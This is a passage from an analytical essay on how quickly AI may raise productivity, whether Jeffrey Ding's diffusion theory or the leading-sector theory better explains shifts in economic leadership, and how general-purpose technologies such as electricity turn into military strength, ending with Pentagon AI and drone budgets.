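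Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, after its shape on a graph. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would have put American total factor productivity about 16% above the official figure by the end of 2017. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dip among American manufacturers that adopted AI between 2017 and 2021. They lost productivity at first, and those that had started early tended to do better later. Most of this AI was for tasks such as inspecting products and predicting breakdowns, and it predated chatbots.

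The J-curve argument has a weakness. A useless technology also produces no gain at first, so believers can explain away any disappointing figure as preparation. Telling a slow technology from a useless one requires checking whether firms are spending time and money on reorganisation, and whether those that began earliest have started to become more productive than the rest.

### Forecasts for AI

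The best-known cautious forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each of them. The steps are:

1. AI could affect about 20% of American work, measured by wages. This comes from the exposure study by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues.
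2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27%, the average from two experiments, one with writers and one with customer service agents.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of those tasks, so the total cost of each falls by about 15%.
5. 4.6% × 15% gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over ten years.

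Acemoglu's estimate for AI's first decade works out to about 0.07 percentage points a year. On Fogel's view, steam added 0.04 points a year through productivity alone from 1830 to 1850 and 0.21 from 1850 to 1870, so the AI estimate falls between the two. Acemoglu then lowers it to about 0.55% over the whole decade, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and check, and much of the remaining work is harder.

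The second step is the easiest to challenge. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for its own purpose. A language model does thousands of different tasks without custom building, so more of them may be worth doing with AI. The savings in step three come from tools available in 2023 or earlier, and models have improved since. Acemoglu also leaves out most of what AI might do for scientific research. He considers large gains there unlikely within ten years.

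Small changes in these figures change the result a lot because the formula multiplies them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with other estimates of exposure, cost savings and adoption, and found that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years the median adds about 7% to productivity, ten times Acemoglu's result. When they assumed instead that AI would match the boost from electricity in the 1920s or from computers around 2000, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. They largely assumed the answer in this second estimate, because they took the best decade of each older technology and supposed that AI's best decade would be the next one.

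Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That period begins only once about half of businesses have adopted AI, so the forecast is of little use for estimating when the gains will start.

### Measurements so far

Experiments on single tasks often find that AI raises productivity substantially. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer service agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, and found that agents using it resolved 15% more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

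Other work is less suited to AI, and people can misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, programmers from the first experiment finished about 18% sooner with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. Some programmers had refused to take part or to submit certain tasks because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated speedup too low.

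This matters for national estimates, because many of them rely on workers' own reports. In November 2025, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming calculated from such reports for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI was saving about 1.6% of all American working hours. If workers turned all that time into output, productivity would have risen by a little over 1% since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, more than Acemoglu expected in a decade. But workers may have overestimated the savings, as METR's programmers did, or spent the saved time on something else.

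*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers with official data on pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the study ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on earnings or hours. This does not prove that productivity failed to rise, because firms could have produced more without paying workers more.

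Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues forecast on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect so far. That forecast amounts to almost half a percentage point a year, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's. The executives have seen what AI does in their own firms, but they have also heard a lot of advertising for it.

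### Whether AI will be faster

The lag has shortened with each technology. Steam took about eighty years, electricity about forty, and computers about twenty-five, counting from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 to the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. If this pattern continued, AI would take roughly fifteen years. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the projected date depends on the starting point. It would be 2027 counting from the Toronto team's success in recognising images in 2012, or 2037 counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

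There are better reasons to expect a short wait with AI. A factory switching to electricity in 1900 needed motors, wiring and usually its own generator, while an office adopting AI already has computers and an internet connection. The Census figure for American businesses using AI reached 22% less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, while electric motors took about 26 years from their first use in a factory to supply a quarter of factory power. This comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because a business counts as a user if it uses AI at all, whereas the motor figure measures the share of factory power that electricity supplied.

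Unlike an electric motor, AI could also help firms adopt it. Detroit Edison had to send engineers to show each customer how to use its product. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, explain to staff how to use it and suggest how to rearrange their work. If the work of preparing is what holds firms back, and AI can do much of it, the flat part of the J-curve will be shorter than it was for electricity.

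Better software will not remove every obstacle to using AI. A hospital has to decide who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake, and a bank has to satisfy its regulator. Managers may not want to reorganise departments they spent years building. In fields where errors have serious consequences, someone still has to check the output, which can use up the time AI saves. Most firms also still use AI in shallow ways, closer to the single motor at Taftville than to the redesigned factories of the 1920s.

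How long the productivity gains take to arrive affects how much a country loses by slowing down. If AI adds 0.68 points a year to productivity, Aghion and Bunel's median estimate, a safety rule that delays the whole process by six months would leave output about a third of a percent lower than otherwise for as long as the gains continued. With Acemoglu's figure, output would be about a thirtieth of a percent lower. If firms are still working out how to use the models they already have, delaying only the next model by six months would reduce output even less.

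## How technology changes which country leads the world economy

A productivity gain that every country shares equally does not change which of them leads. But if AI raised one country's annual productivity growth by 0.68 percentage points, Aghion and Bunel's median estimate, and its rival's by half as much, the first country's productivity would rise about 14% relative to its rival's over forty years. Scholars of international politics disagree about which country gets the larger gain. The older view is that it goes to the country that dominates the new industry early. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that it goes to the country that uses the technology most widely, and that widespread use takes decades to achieve.

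### Early profits or wide use

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry whose early profits supposedly lift the country that dominates it. The country's firms make a breakthrough, and for some years nobody else can sell the product. They charge high prices at home and abroad, spend the profits on further improvements, and buy from local suppliers, who grow too. Eventually foreign firms learn to make the product and the profits shrink, so the country needs another breakthrough to stay ahead. The IMF (2024), in a magazine review of Ding's book, says historians such as Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, popularized this theory.

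Ding doubts that one industry can lift a whole economy for long. Suppose a new industry makes up 5% of an economy and its productivity grows by 8% a year. It adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth, and less once foreign competitors arrive. If a general-purpose technology raises productivity by 1% a year in industries that make up 60% of the economy, it adds 0.6 points, though this gain comes late because those industries must first learn to use the technology.

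| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades after it |
| What puts a country ahead | Dominating innovation in the new industry | Using the technology more widely than rivals do |
| Where growth happens | In a few industries and their suppliers | Across most of the economy |
| What a government should build | Top research centres, and barriers that keep secrets in | Broad technical education, and links between universities and ordinary firms |

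Ding puts most weight on education. A country needs large numbers of ordinary engineers because every industry has to adapt the technology to its own work. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange their machines for electric motors. Ding calls the schools, colleges and technical associations that train these engineers "skill infrastructure".

Both theories are about economic power. In the podcast interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding told Jordan Schneider that he focuses on it because a country can turn economic strength into military strength and prestige. He counts a country as a great power only if its economy is large and efficient, because a populous country with low productivity cannot keep growing for long.

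### Britain, 1780 to 1840

British industrial output and total factor productivity began to climb steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame were invented in the 1760s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of Ding's book. These machines let British mills spin yarn far more cheaply than anyone else, and by 1830 cotton goods made up about half of British exports. Most leading-sector accounts say cotton made Britain rich, but if its profits had lifted the country, growth should have sped up across the economy soon after the mills opened.

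Ding gives the main role to iron. In an interview with The Wire China, he said that cheap iron made the first stage of mechanisation possible and that iron machinery then spread gradually from one industry to the next. Steam was still adding almost nothing to British growth in 1830, so it cannot have had the main role before then.

France and the Netherlands, Britain's main economic rivals, could import or copy British inventions, but according to Ding they had fewer people who could build, install and repair machines. British mechanics could also attend evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. Most of these institutes opened after 1820, however, so earlier mechanics must have learned through apprenticeships.

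The late surge in productivity counts against the leading-sector theory, but the effects of cotton and iron are hard to separate. Cotton mills were among the largest buyers of iron machinery, and Ding credits the skills of machine makers, many of whom learned their trade by supplying those mills. Profits from cotton could therefore have paid for some of the mechanisation that later spread to other industries.

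### America, Britain and Germany, 1870 to 1914

By the First World War the United States had the world's largest economy and had overtaken Britain in output per person. Leading-sector accounts of the period concentrate on steel, chemicals, electrical equipment and cars. Germany matched or surpassed the United States in several of these industries, so it is hard to explain America's lead by its strength in them.

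Ding's answer is interchangeable manufacture, known at the time as the American system. Machine tools cut parts that were similar enough to fit any copy of the product, so workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. Government armouries developed the method to make guns, and other manufacturers then used it for sewing machines, bicycles and much else. It required mechanical engineers in ordinary factories across the country. Ding told Schneider that the land-grant universities, which the federal government had endowed with public land, spread the training of these engineers far beyond the elite universities.

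Electric motors made little difference to the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, so electrification cannot explain America's rise before 1914, although the Foundation for American Innovation's review also lists it among the causes. If Ding is correct, interchangeable manufacture accounted for most of that rise, and it grew out of the armouries of the early nineteenth century.

Chemistry is the clearest example of the contrast between inventing a technology and using it. The British chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but before the First World War German firms were making more than four-fifths of the world's supply, thanks to excellent university chemists and large company laboratories. Germany dominated this leading sector for decades without becoming the world's most productive economy.

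Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, that American firms were better than German firms at applying basic chemical processes in many industries. American universities developed chemical engineering, which breaks the making of paper, petrol, sugar or soap into the same few operations, such as distilling, filtering and drying. An engineer who learned these operations could work in any of these industries. German firms more often paired a research chemist with a mechanical engineer, and each pair knew one product.

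The dates fit Ding's argument poorly here. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching chemical engineering in 1888, but the idea of common operations got its name only in 1915, and the discipline had its largest effects in oil refining after that. Chemical engineering therefore does little to explain why America was already ahead in 1914, though it helps explain why America later gained more from chemistry than Germany did.

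### Japan, 1960 to 2000

In the 1980s, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and made about half of the world's semiconductors. Ding told Schneider that a poll late in the decade found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat to national security. The leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. Instead, Japan's total factor productivity reached about 90% of the American level and stalled in the 1990s.

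This is Ding's best case, because the two theories led to opposite expectations. Japan dominated the production of several key information technologies, but its other industries adopted computers more slowly than American ones did. Ding (2021) found in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the doctoral thesis behind the book, that the gap in computer use between the two countries widened during the 1990s, when Japan stopped catching up.

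Ding blames a shortage of software engineers. Japan set up centres of excellence at a few universities, but its centralised system was slow to create computer science courses elsewhere. American universities could set up new courses without waiting for a ministry, and the United States also attracted many foreign students and programmers.

Japan's share and property prices also collapsed after 1990, and its banks spent years carrying bad loans. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stagnation. David Kang, another contributor to the 2025 roundtable, thinks Japan never had a realistic chance of matching the American economy, because its population was far smaller and it would have needed much higher output per person. He also blames political complacency. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, and he calculates that 3% growth would have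 made it nearly twice as large in 2019 as it actually was.

Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output at 71%. These two figures must be based on different prices, because with about half of America's population and 85% of its output per person, Japan would have had an economy a little over 40% as large. The 71% probably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. Kang has a good argument about size, but population does not explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up.

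The Soviet Union, which Ding discusses in a separate article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), was another country that innovated well but struggled to spread its innovations. It spent heavily on research, trained large numbers of scientists and launched the first satellite. But central planners had no good way to move new methods from the laboratory into ordinary factories, and the country failed to computerise at scale.

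### How much the cases can prove

Both theories let scholars choose their facts after they know the result. Scholars of leading sectors have published conflicting lists of which industries led, and Ding had several general-purpose technologies to choose from. For Britain, he considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system in his thesis before settling on iron. Daniel Drezner, who once summarised the leading-sector view, now thinks Ding is right about the past but doubts that Ding's theory is much use for the future, because nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will prove general. Ding answers that researchers can make a fair guess by counting how many different fields of technology appear in the patents that mention a given technology. AI would score well on this measure.

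Wei and Solingen raise a similar problem about institutions. The explanation is circular if the evidence that a country had the right kind of education is that the technology spread there. Ding concedes that he does not specify which arrangements work. They have ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but he says they all serve to give many people the engineering knowledge a technology needs.

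Ding tries to avoid this circular reasoning with a statistical test in the book. He compares advanced and emerging economies between 1995 and 2020 and finds that those with broader education in software engineering adopted computers more widely. The test extends the argument beyond great powers and measures education separately from its supposed result. But rich countries can afford both universities and computers, and a regression can only partly correct for that. The test also covers only one part of Ding's theory, the link from skills to use. It cannot show that wide use changes which country leads, because no country overtook the United States in those years. The evidence for that is still the three historical cases.

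A more serious problem with using those cases to argue against the importance of being first is that, in each of them, the country that used the general-purpose technology most widely had also done much to develop it. Britain pioneered iron machinery, and America pioneered interchangeable manufacture. American firms developed the microprocessor, the personal computer and most of the leading software, so Japan led in making many components but never in computing as a whole. Ding's thesis discusses the rival explanation that Microsoft and Intel captured the gains by controlling the industry's standards. The cases show that dominating a profitable industry is not enough to make a country the world's economic leader, but in none of them did a country far behind in developing a general-purpose technology take the lead by using it better.

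Innovation and use also reinforce each other, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory implies. Wei and Solingen acknowledge that early monopolists might also spread a technology more widely, but consider Japan good evidence that this doesn't always happen. One counterexample is enough to refute a strict rule, but governments can't use it to work out how much an early lead is worth.

Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics. If a change in economic leadership begins decades before anyone can see it, few politicians will pay for the schools that would prevent it. Ding agrees that the politics need more study, and suggests they are difficult partly because the benefits of wide use of a technology go to a large, scattered group, while the benefits of supporting one industry go to a few firms that can organise and lobby. That may help explain why politicians hear more about winning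 the AI race than about training people to use AI in hospitals and small factories.

### The United States and China

Ding expects that how widely each country uses AI will decide whether China overtakes the United States, and he thinks the United States is in the better position. In his 2023 article, he sorted the measures in the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries, into those that reflect inventing and those that reflect spreading inventions. China's average rank was about 14th on the first group and 47th on the second. The data are several years old and predate ChatGPT.

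Newer figures are less clear-cut. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used software to detect AI-written code in projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the code in the American sample and between 12% and 24% in Germany, France, India, Russia and China. This method measures actual work instead of relying on surveys, but it covers only programmers and misses the many Chinese developers who keep their code on domestic sites or in private.

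Estimates of how many people use AI vary even more. Microsoft reported that 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese were using it in the second half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 43% of the whole population and more than twice as many as a year earlier. Microsoft relies mainly on usage data from its own products, which are much less common in China, so its Chinese figure is probably too low. The Chinese agency counts anyone who used AI even briefly over a period. The nearest American equivalent is a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which about 55% of adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2025. By that comparison, the American lead is modest and may be shrinking.

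According to the theory, use inside firms matters more than use by individuals, but China publishes no figure comparable with the Census Bureau's 22% for American businesses. Chinese firms have historically been slower to move their records and software to the cloud, which makes AI harder to install. But Chinese factories adopt machinery quickly. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, but their number is evidence against the idea that China is generally bad at putting technology to use.

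To compare AI skills, Ding counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He was measuring breadth, so a university with one such researcher counts the same as a university with a hundred. The count may understate China's strength in vocational training, which produces people who install and maintain systems but don't publish. In 2025, Beijing's schools also began giving every pupil at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. The United States still has the advantage of attracting foreign engineers, but its government has been making entry harder. In September 2025 it introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications for the main skilled-worker visa. Ding warns against shutting out Chinese students in particular, because many of them become the ordinary AI engineers that American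 firms need.

The two countries also have different strengths in infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in large AI systems in March 2025, and China about 15%. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds new power stations faster. Computing power is scarcer than electricity for now, and it limits wide use of AI as well as research, because a model that millions of firms use every day needs many chips to run.

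China's government also appears to have adopted much of Ding's reasoning. Ding told The Wire China that Chinese leaders have studied earlier industrial revolutions and want their country to do better in the next one. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, farming, health care and public services, and to raise the use of AI devices and software agents in key areas above 70% by 2027. Such a target can lead local officials to count any chatbot on a computer as a success. In reviews of Ding's book, Drezner sees an obsession with leading sectors in China's record, while Victor Seow, a Harvard historian, sees a country that has learned to invest in education and infrastructure but has yet to show that it can overcome older obstacles.

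Kang thinks that China has a far better chance than Japan ever had. China has about four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American economy. He also cites an estimate from Ding's book that productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, which suggests that China did more than add workers and machines. Ding replies that China's economy is only about 65% as large as America's, a smaller share than Japan reached at its peak, and is further behind in productivity. The 65% figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than America's, so China may have taken the lead in size before AI played any part, though America remains far ahead in efficiency.

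The two theories predict different things. If the leading-sector theory is right, growth should speed up within about ten years across the whole economy of the country whose firms earn most of the world's profits from AI models and chips. If Ding is right, those profits are a poor guide, and a better one is whether hospitals, shops and builders are producing more per worker. The relative position of the United States and China might then not change until the 2040s or later. But the United States currently leads in the AI industry and, by Ding's measures, in the skills for using it, so if it stays ahead, supporters of both theories will be able to claim they were right. It would be a clearer test if the United States kept the best AI companies while Chinese productivity caught up.

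### What remains of the race argument

Ding agrees with advocates of an AI race on one major point, that general-purpose technologies have changed which country leads the world economy and AI could do so again. Anyone who accepts his historical cases has reason to treat AI as more important than nuclear weapons for national wealth.

The same cases make it hard to argue that a lead of a few months in the best models will decide which country leads the world economy. Germany led in dyes for decades and Japan in memory chips for years, but neither became the world's leading economy. If the gains from AI take twenty years or more to arrive, a country that gets each new model half a year late loses little, provided it has the engineers to use it.

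A firm must also be able to get the technology. Nobody in America could switch off an American machine tool once a foreign factory had bought it, but a company that sells AI over the internet can stop serving a country overnight, and a government can order it to. Wei and Solingen criticise Ding for paying too little attention to this kind of dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that relies on its own models, or on models that anyone can download and run, is safer from a cut-off, though it may have to accept somewhat weaker ones. A country therefore needs to stay near the front in developing AI, or have reliable access to models from a developer that does, but it does not need to be first.

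Ding's theory no longer applies if AI makes widespread human training unnecessary. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might spread in a new way because it replaces workers and can help to reproduce itself. If an AI system could reorganise a hospital or run a factory without local engineers, a shortage of trained people would no longer slow adoption, and the country with the best system and the most chips could gain much sooner. So far most firms still need people to make AI useful. American policy has nevertheless concentrated on keeping advanced technology from reaching China. Ding thinks this repeats the leading-sector mistake, especially when fear of leaks keeps out students who would have spent their careers putting AI to work in American firms.

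## How civilian technology becomes military strength

A general-purpose technology adds to military strength in three ways. It makes a country richer, so the country can buy more weapons. It improves the civilian industry that armed forces buy from and recruit from, and soldiers can use it directly in weapons, logistics, intelligence and command. Electricity helped armed forces in all three ways, but slowly, and it helped most where civilian industry was already strong. If AI follows the same course, a few months' lead in the best models will give little advantage to an army that needs years to change how it works.

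### Taxes, industry and direct use

The gain from extra tax revenue is the easiest to estimate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the committee's defence budget, nearly $1.1 trillion, at 3.22% of GDP. If AI makes the American economy 7% larger after ten years, as Aghion and Bunel's median estimate implies, the same share of GDP would provide about $75 billion more a year. On Acemoglu's estimate, it would provide about $7.5 billion more. Congress could add the $75 billion now by raising defence spending to 3.45% of GDP, so extra growth matters for military strength mainly over several decades.

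A more productive economy may also get more fighting power out of each dollar. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987. He found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively, independent of the size of their economies. Such countries also tend to have better schools and governments, so technology may explain only part of the pattern.

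Armed forces can also use technology that they did not pay to develop. Pruet and colleagues report that the Pentagon planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024.

A navy could use the same model directly to schedule repairs, sort intercepted messages and write software. That is why Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, said in the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that people looking for AI's equivalent of the nuclear weapon or the stealth bomber are missing the point.

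Pruet and colleagues give a less obvious example from military planning. Some moves look good for several steps and then turn out badly, such as relying on a supply route that works until the enemy destroys its only bridge. A commander whose AI can plan eight steps ahead could lure an opponent who plans only six into such a move, so a small improvement in planning might bring a sudden advantage. Pruet and colleagues offer no evidence from a war or an exercise, and a real commander seldom knows enough about the enemy to calculate eight steps ahead.

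### What electricity did for armed forces

To predict AI's military effects, Ding and Dafoe studied military uses of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They expected a general-purpose technology to improve many parts of an armed force instead of producing one decisive weapon, and to raise arms production by making industry more efficient. They expected both changes to take decades, and the technology to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

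There is good evidence that electricity had a wide range of military uses. Armed forces used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns, though not for the army-destroying rays that writers in the 1890s had imagined. The dreadnought, the most powerful battleship of the time, relied on electrical range-finding and communications to hit distant targets. In the First World War, British listeners tracked German submarines by their radio messages.

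The evidence on arms production is weaker. Electric motors helped factories mass-produce standard weapons, and the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together. But the United States also had a larger population and factories beyond the reach of enemy bombers. Ding and Dafoe do not estimate how many more aircraft it built because of electricity.

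Armed forces were slow to adopt electrical technology. Even the leading ones did not use the main inventions widely until just before the First World War, and others took until the 1920s or later. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers feared that it would weaken their authority on their own ships.

Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for skilled people. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Russia's army tried to make up for a weak civilian industry by funding research, training scientists and subsidising firms. This had some success, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its experts on electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and the war cut off the transformers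 and instruments it imported. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned that army's marching orders from its messages, and they took 100,000 Russian prisoners.

Russia's poverty or bad organisation might explain all this, with electricity playing no part. To check, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which were new at the same time but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and in the Baltic its best class sank eight merchant ships, compared with 15 for the British submarines there. The check is rough, because any country, whatever its electrical industry, will find it easier to train a few hundred submariners than to teach millions of soldiers to use radio safely. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that electricity is a single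 case.

They predict from it that AI will matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and planning than in autonomous weapons. They think the full effects could take until about the 2050s to appear, roughly forty years after the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They expect ordinary engineers to matter more than star researchers, as in Ding's account of economic growth. Since the countries with the strongest armed forces may also have the strongest AI industries, AI could reinforce the existing balance of power.

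In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that AI could instead spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, if companies develop most of it and military uses stay close to civilian ones. His disagreement with Ding and Dafoe is partly about what counts as adoption. Almost any army can buy a drone that recognises a tank, but few can rebuild their supply system around AI. The weakest part of Ding and Dafoe's forecast is its date, the 2050s, because it is based on electricity's timetable and because an early use can decide a battle long before most units have the technology, as German interception of Russian radio messages did at Tannenberg.

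### When a technology is strategic

In their earlier paper on strategic assets, Ding and Dafoe give a formula for how much attention a technology deserves from the top of government:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

The externality is the national benefit or harm that a firm or a branch of the armed forces ignores when it makes decisions. Nationalization is how far that effect stays within one country instead of reaching its rivals. The three factors are multiplied together, so a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they are not strategic.

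Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which a large externality can arise, and find all of them in AI.

| Logic | How it works | Example | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Early producers gain experience and scale that newcomers struggle to match | Aircraft engines, where Chinese firms lag despite state support | Platforms with more users collect more data and improve their models |
| Infrastructure | Benefits spread to many users who did not pay for them | Radar, which Britain built into its air defences while the German navy hid its work from the air force | Uses across most industries and military branches |
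| Dependency | An enemy can cut off a supply that has few substitutes | Nitrates for explosives, which Germany imported from Chile until the British blockade of the First World War | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |

They consider the infrastructure logic the most important for AI and think that governments pay too much attention to dependency. The dependency logic can call for different policies than either the infrastructure logic or the cumulative logic. When they wrote, American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Banning sales to China exploits China's dependence on that equipment, but it may also shift revenue to Japanese and European competitors, who can spend it on catching up. But the paper dates from 2021, and the cost of building a frontier model has risen so much since then that the cumulative logic may now deserve more weight.

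### Five examples from history

Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. Their examples are the marine chronometer, the telegraph, the steamship, quinine and the stirrup. But the chronometer, quinine and the stirrup each had one main use, so they show only that something other than a weapon can matter in war. The steamship and the telegraph are better examples because they were applications of general-purpose technologies, steam and electricity.

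The steamship is the best-supported example of a civilian technology becoming military strength. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, British steamers such as the *Nemesis* could attack far up Chinese rivers and tow sailing warships against wind and current. By Crafts's figures, steamships were adding almost nothing to British growth at the time. A technology can therefore change a war well before it does much for the economy. The military effect still took decades to arrive, as the *Nemesis* reached China some seventy years after Watt patented his engine.

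The telegraph helped governments move armies, but it did less for commanders in battle. In 1866 Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, used it from Berlin to direct the advance into Austrian territory. But on the night before the decisive battle of Königgrätz, he had to send his most important order by a rider on horseback.

The chronometer let sailors work out their longitude and made long voyages safer. Pruet and colleagues claim that it also soon exposed nations that had been safe from European navies. The dates make this doubtful, since Portugal captured Goa and Malacca in 1510 and 1511, about 250 years before John Harrison built an accurate sea clock. The chronometer's origins were also not purely commercial. In 1714 Parliament offered a prize for a way to find longitude, seven years after a British naval fleet ran onto rocks and lost well over a thousand men.

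Historians disagree about how much quinine, a treatment for malaria, contributed to the European conquest of Africa. Daniel Headrick, whose book Pruet and colleagues cite, gave it a large role. William Cohen replied in 1983 that French forces had conquered much of their African territory without using it systematically, and Philip Curtin showed that cleaner water and better sanitation also reduced soldiers' deaths. In Madagascar in 1895, France lost more than 5,000 men to disease, mostly malaria, and about 25 in combat, although quinine had been on sale for about seventy years.

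The stirrup is the most disputed example. In 1962 Lynn White argued that it let Frankish horsemen charge with a lance without falling off, and that eighth-century rulers handed out land to pay for such cavalry, which produced feudalism. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton challenged this in 1963, as did Bernard Bachrach in 1970. They found little evidence that Frankish armies of the time used many stirrups or depended on cavalry charges.

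### Money and organisation

Horowitz argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Those that require a lot of reorganisation favour newer or more flexible forces, because established ones have careers and habits to protect. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies mastered them.

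AI software is often cheap to copy, though the most advanced systems need a great deal of computing power. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects the advantage of being first to be limited in most uses because AI is a general-purpose technology, but he warns that using it well in war could require considerable organisational change. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

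The Pentagon has had this trouble with software before. Ding and Dafoe recount in their paper on strategic assets that by the mid-1980s its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon created a standard language, Ada, but the services fought the change, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference meant to enforce its use. Commercial programmers meanwhile made faster progress in other languages, so the Ada standard made it harder for the armed forces to benefit from their work.

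Replicator, a recent drone programme, had similar problems. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 it was struggling because it had no permanent home or steady funding, according to Defense One (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Pentagon ran its Replicator drone program for longer than that before giving it up. A country with slightly worse models could therefore put them into service first if it buys them and trains its forces faster. The military had to adjust far less to use the atomic bomb. The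 United States first tested one on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, from a modified bomber with a specially trained crew.

### What the armed forces spend

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to increase funding for its new drone office from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began that October. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military technology, has estimated that AI makes up about 1% of the American defence budget. Whether the drone request alone exceeds that share depends on how much of it counts as AI spending.

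The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) gives a total of $1,450 billion and includes a broad category for new technology and autonomy. The figure in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) covers drones and defences against them, and the one in Edwards's *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (2026) covers data centres and AI supercomputers. These figures may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

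| What the request covers | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
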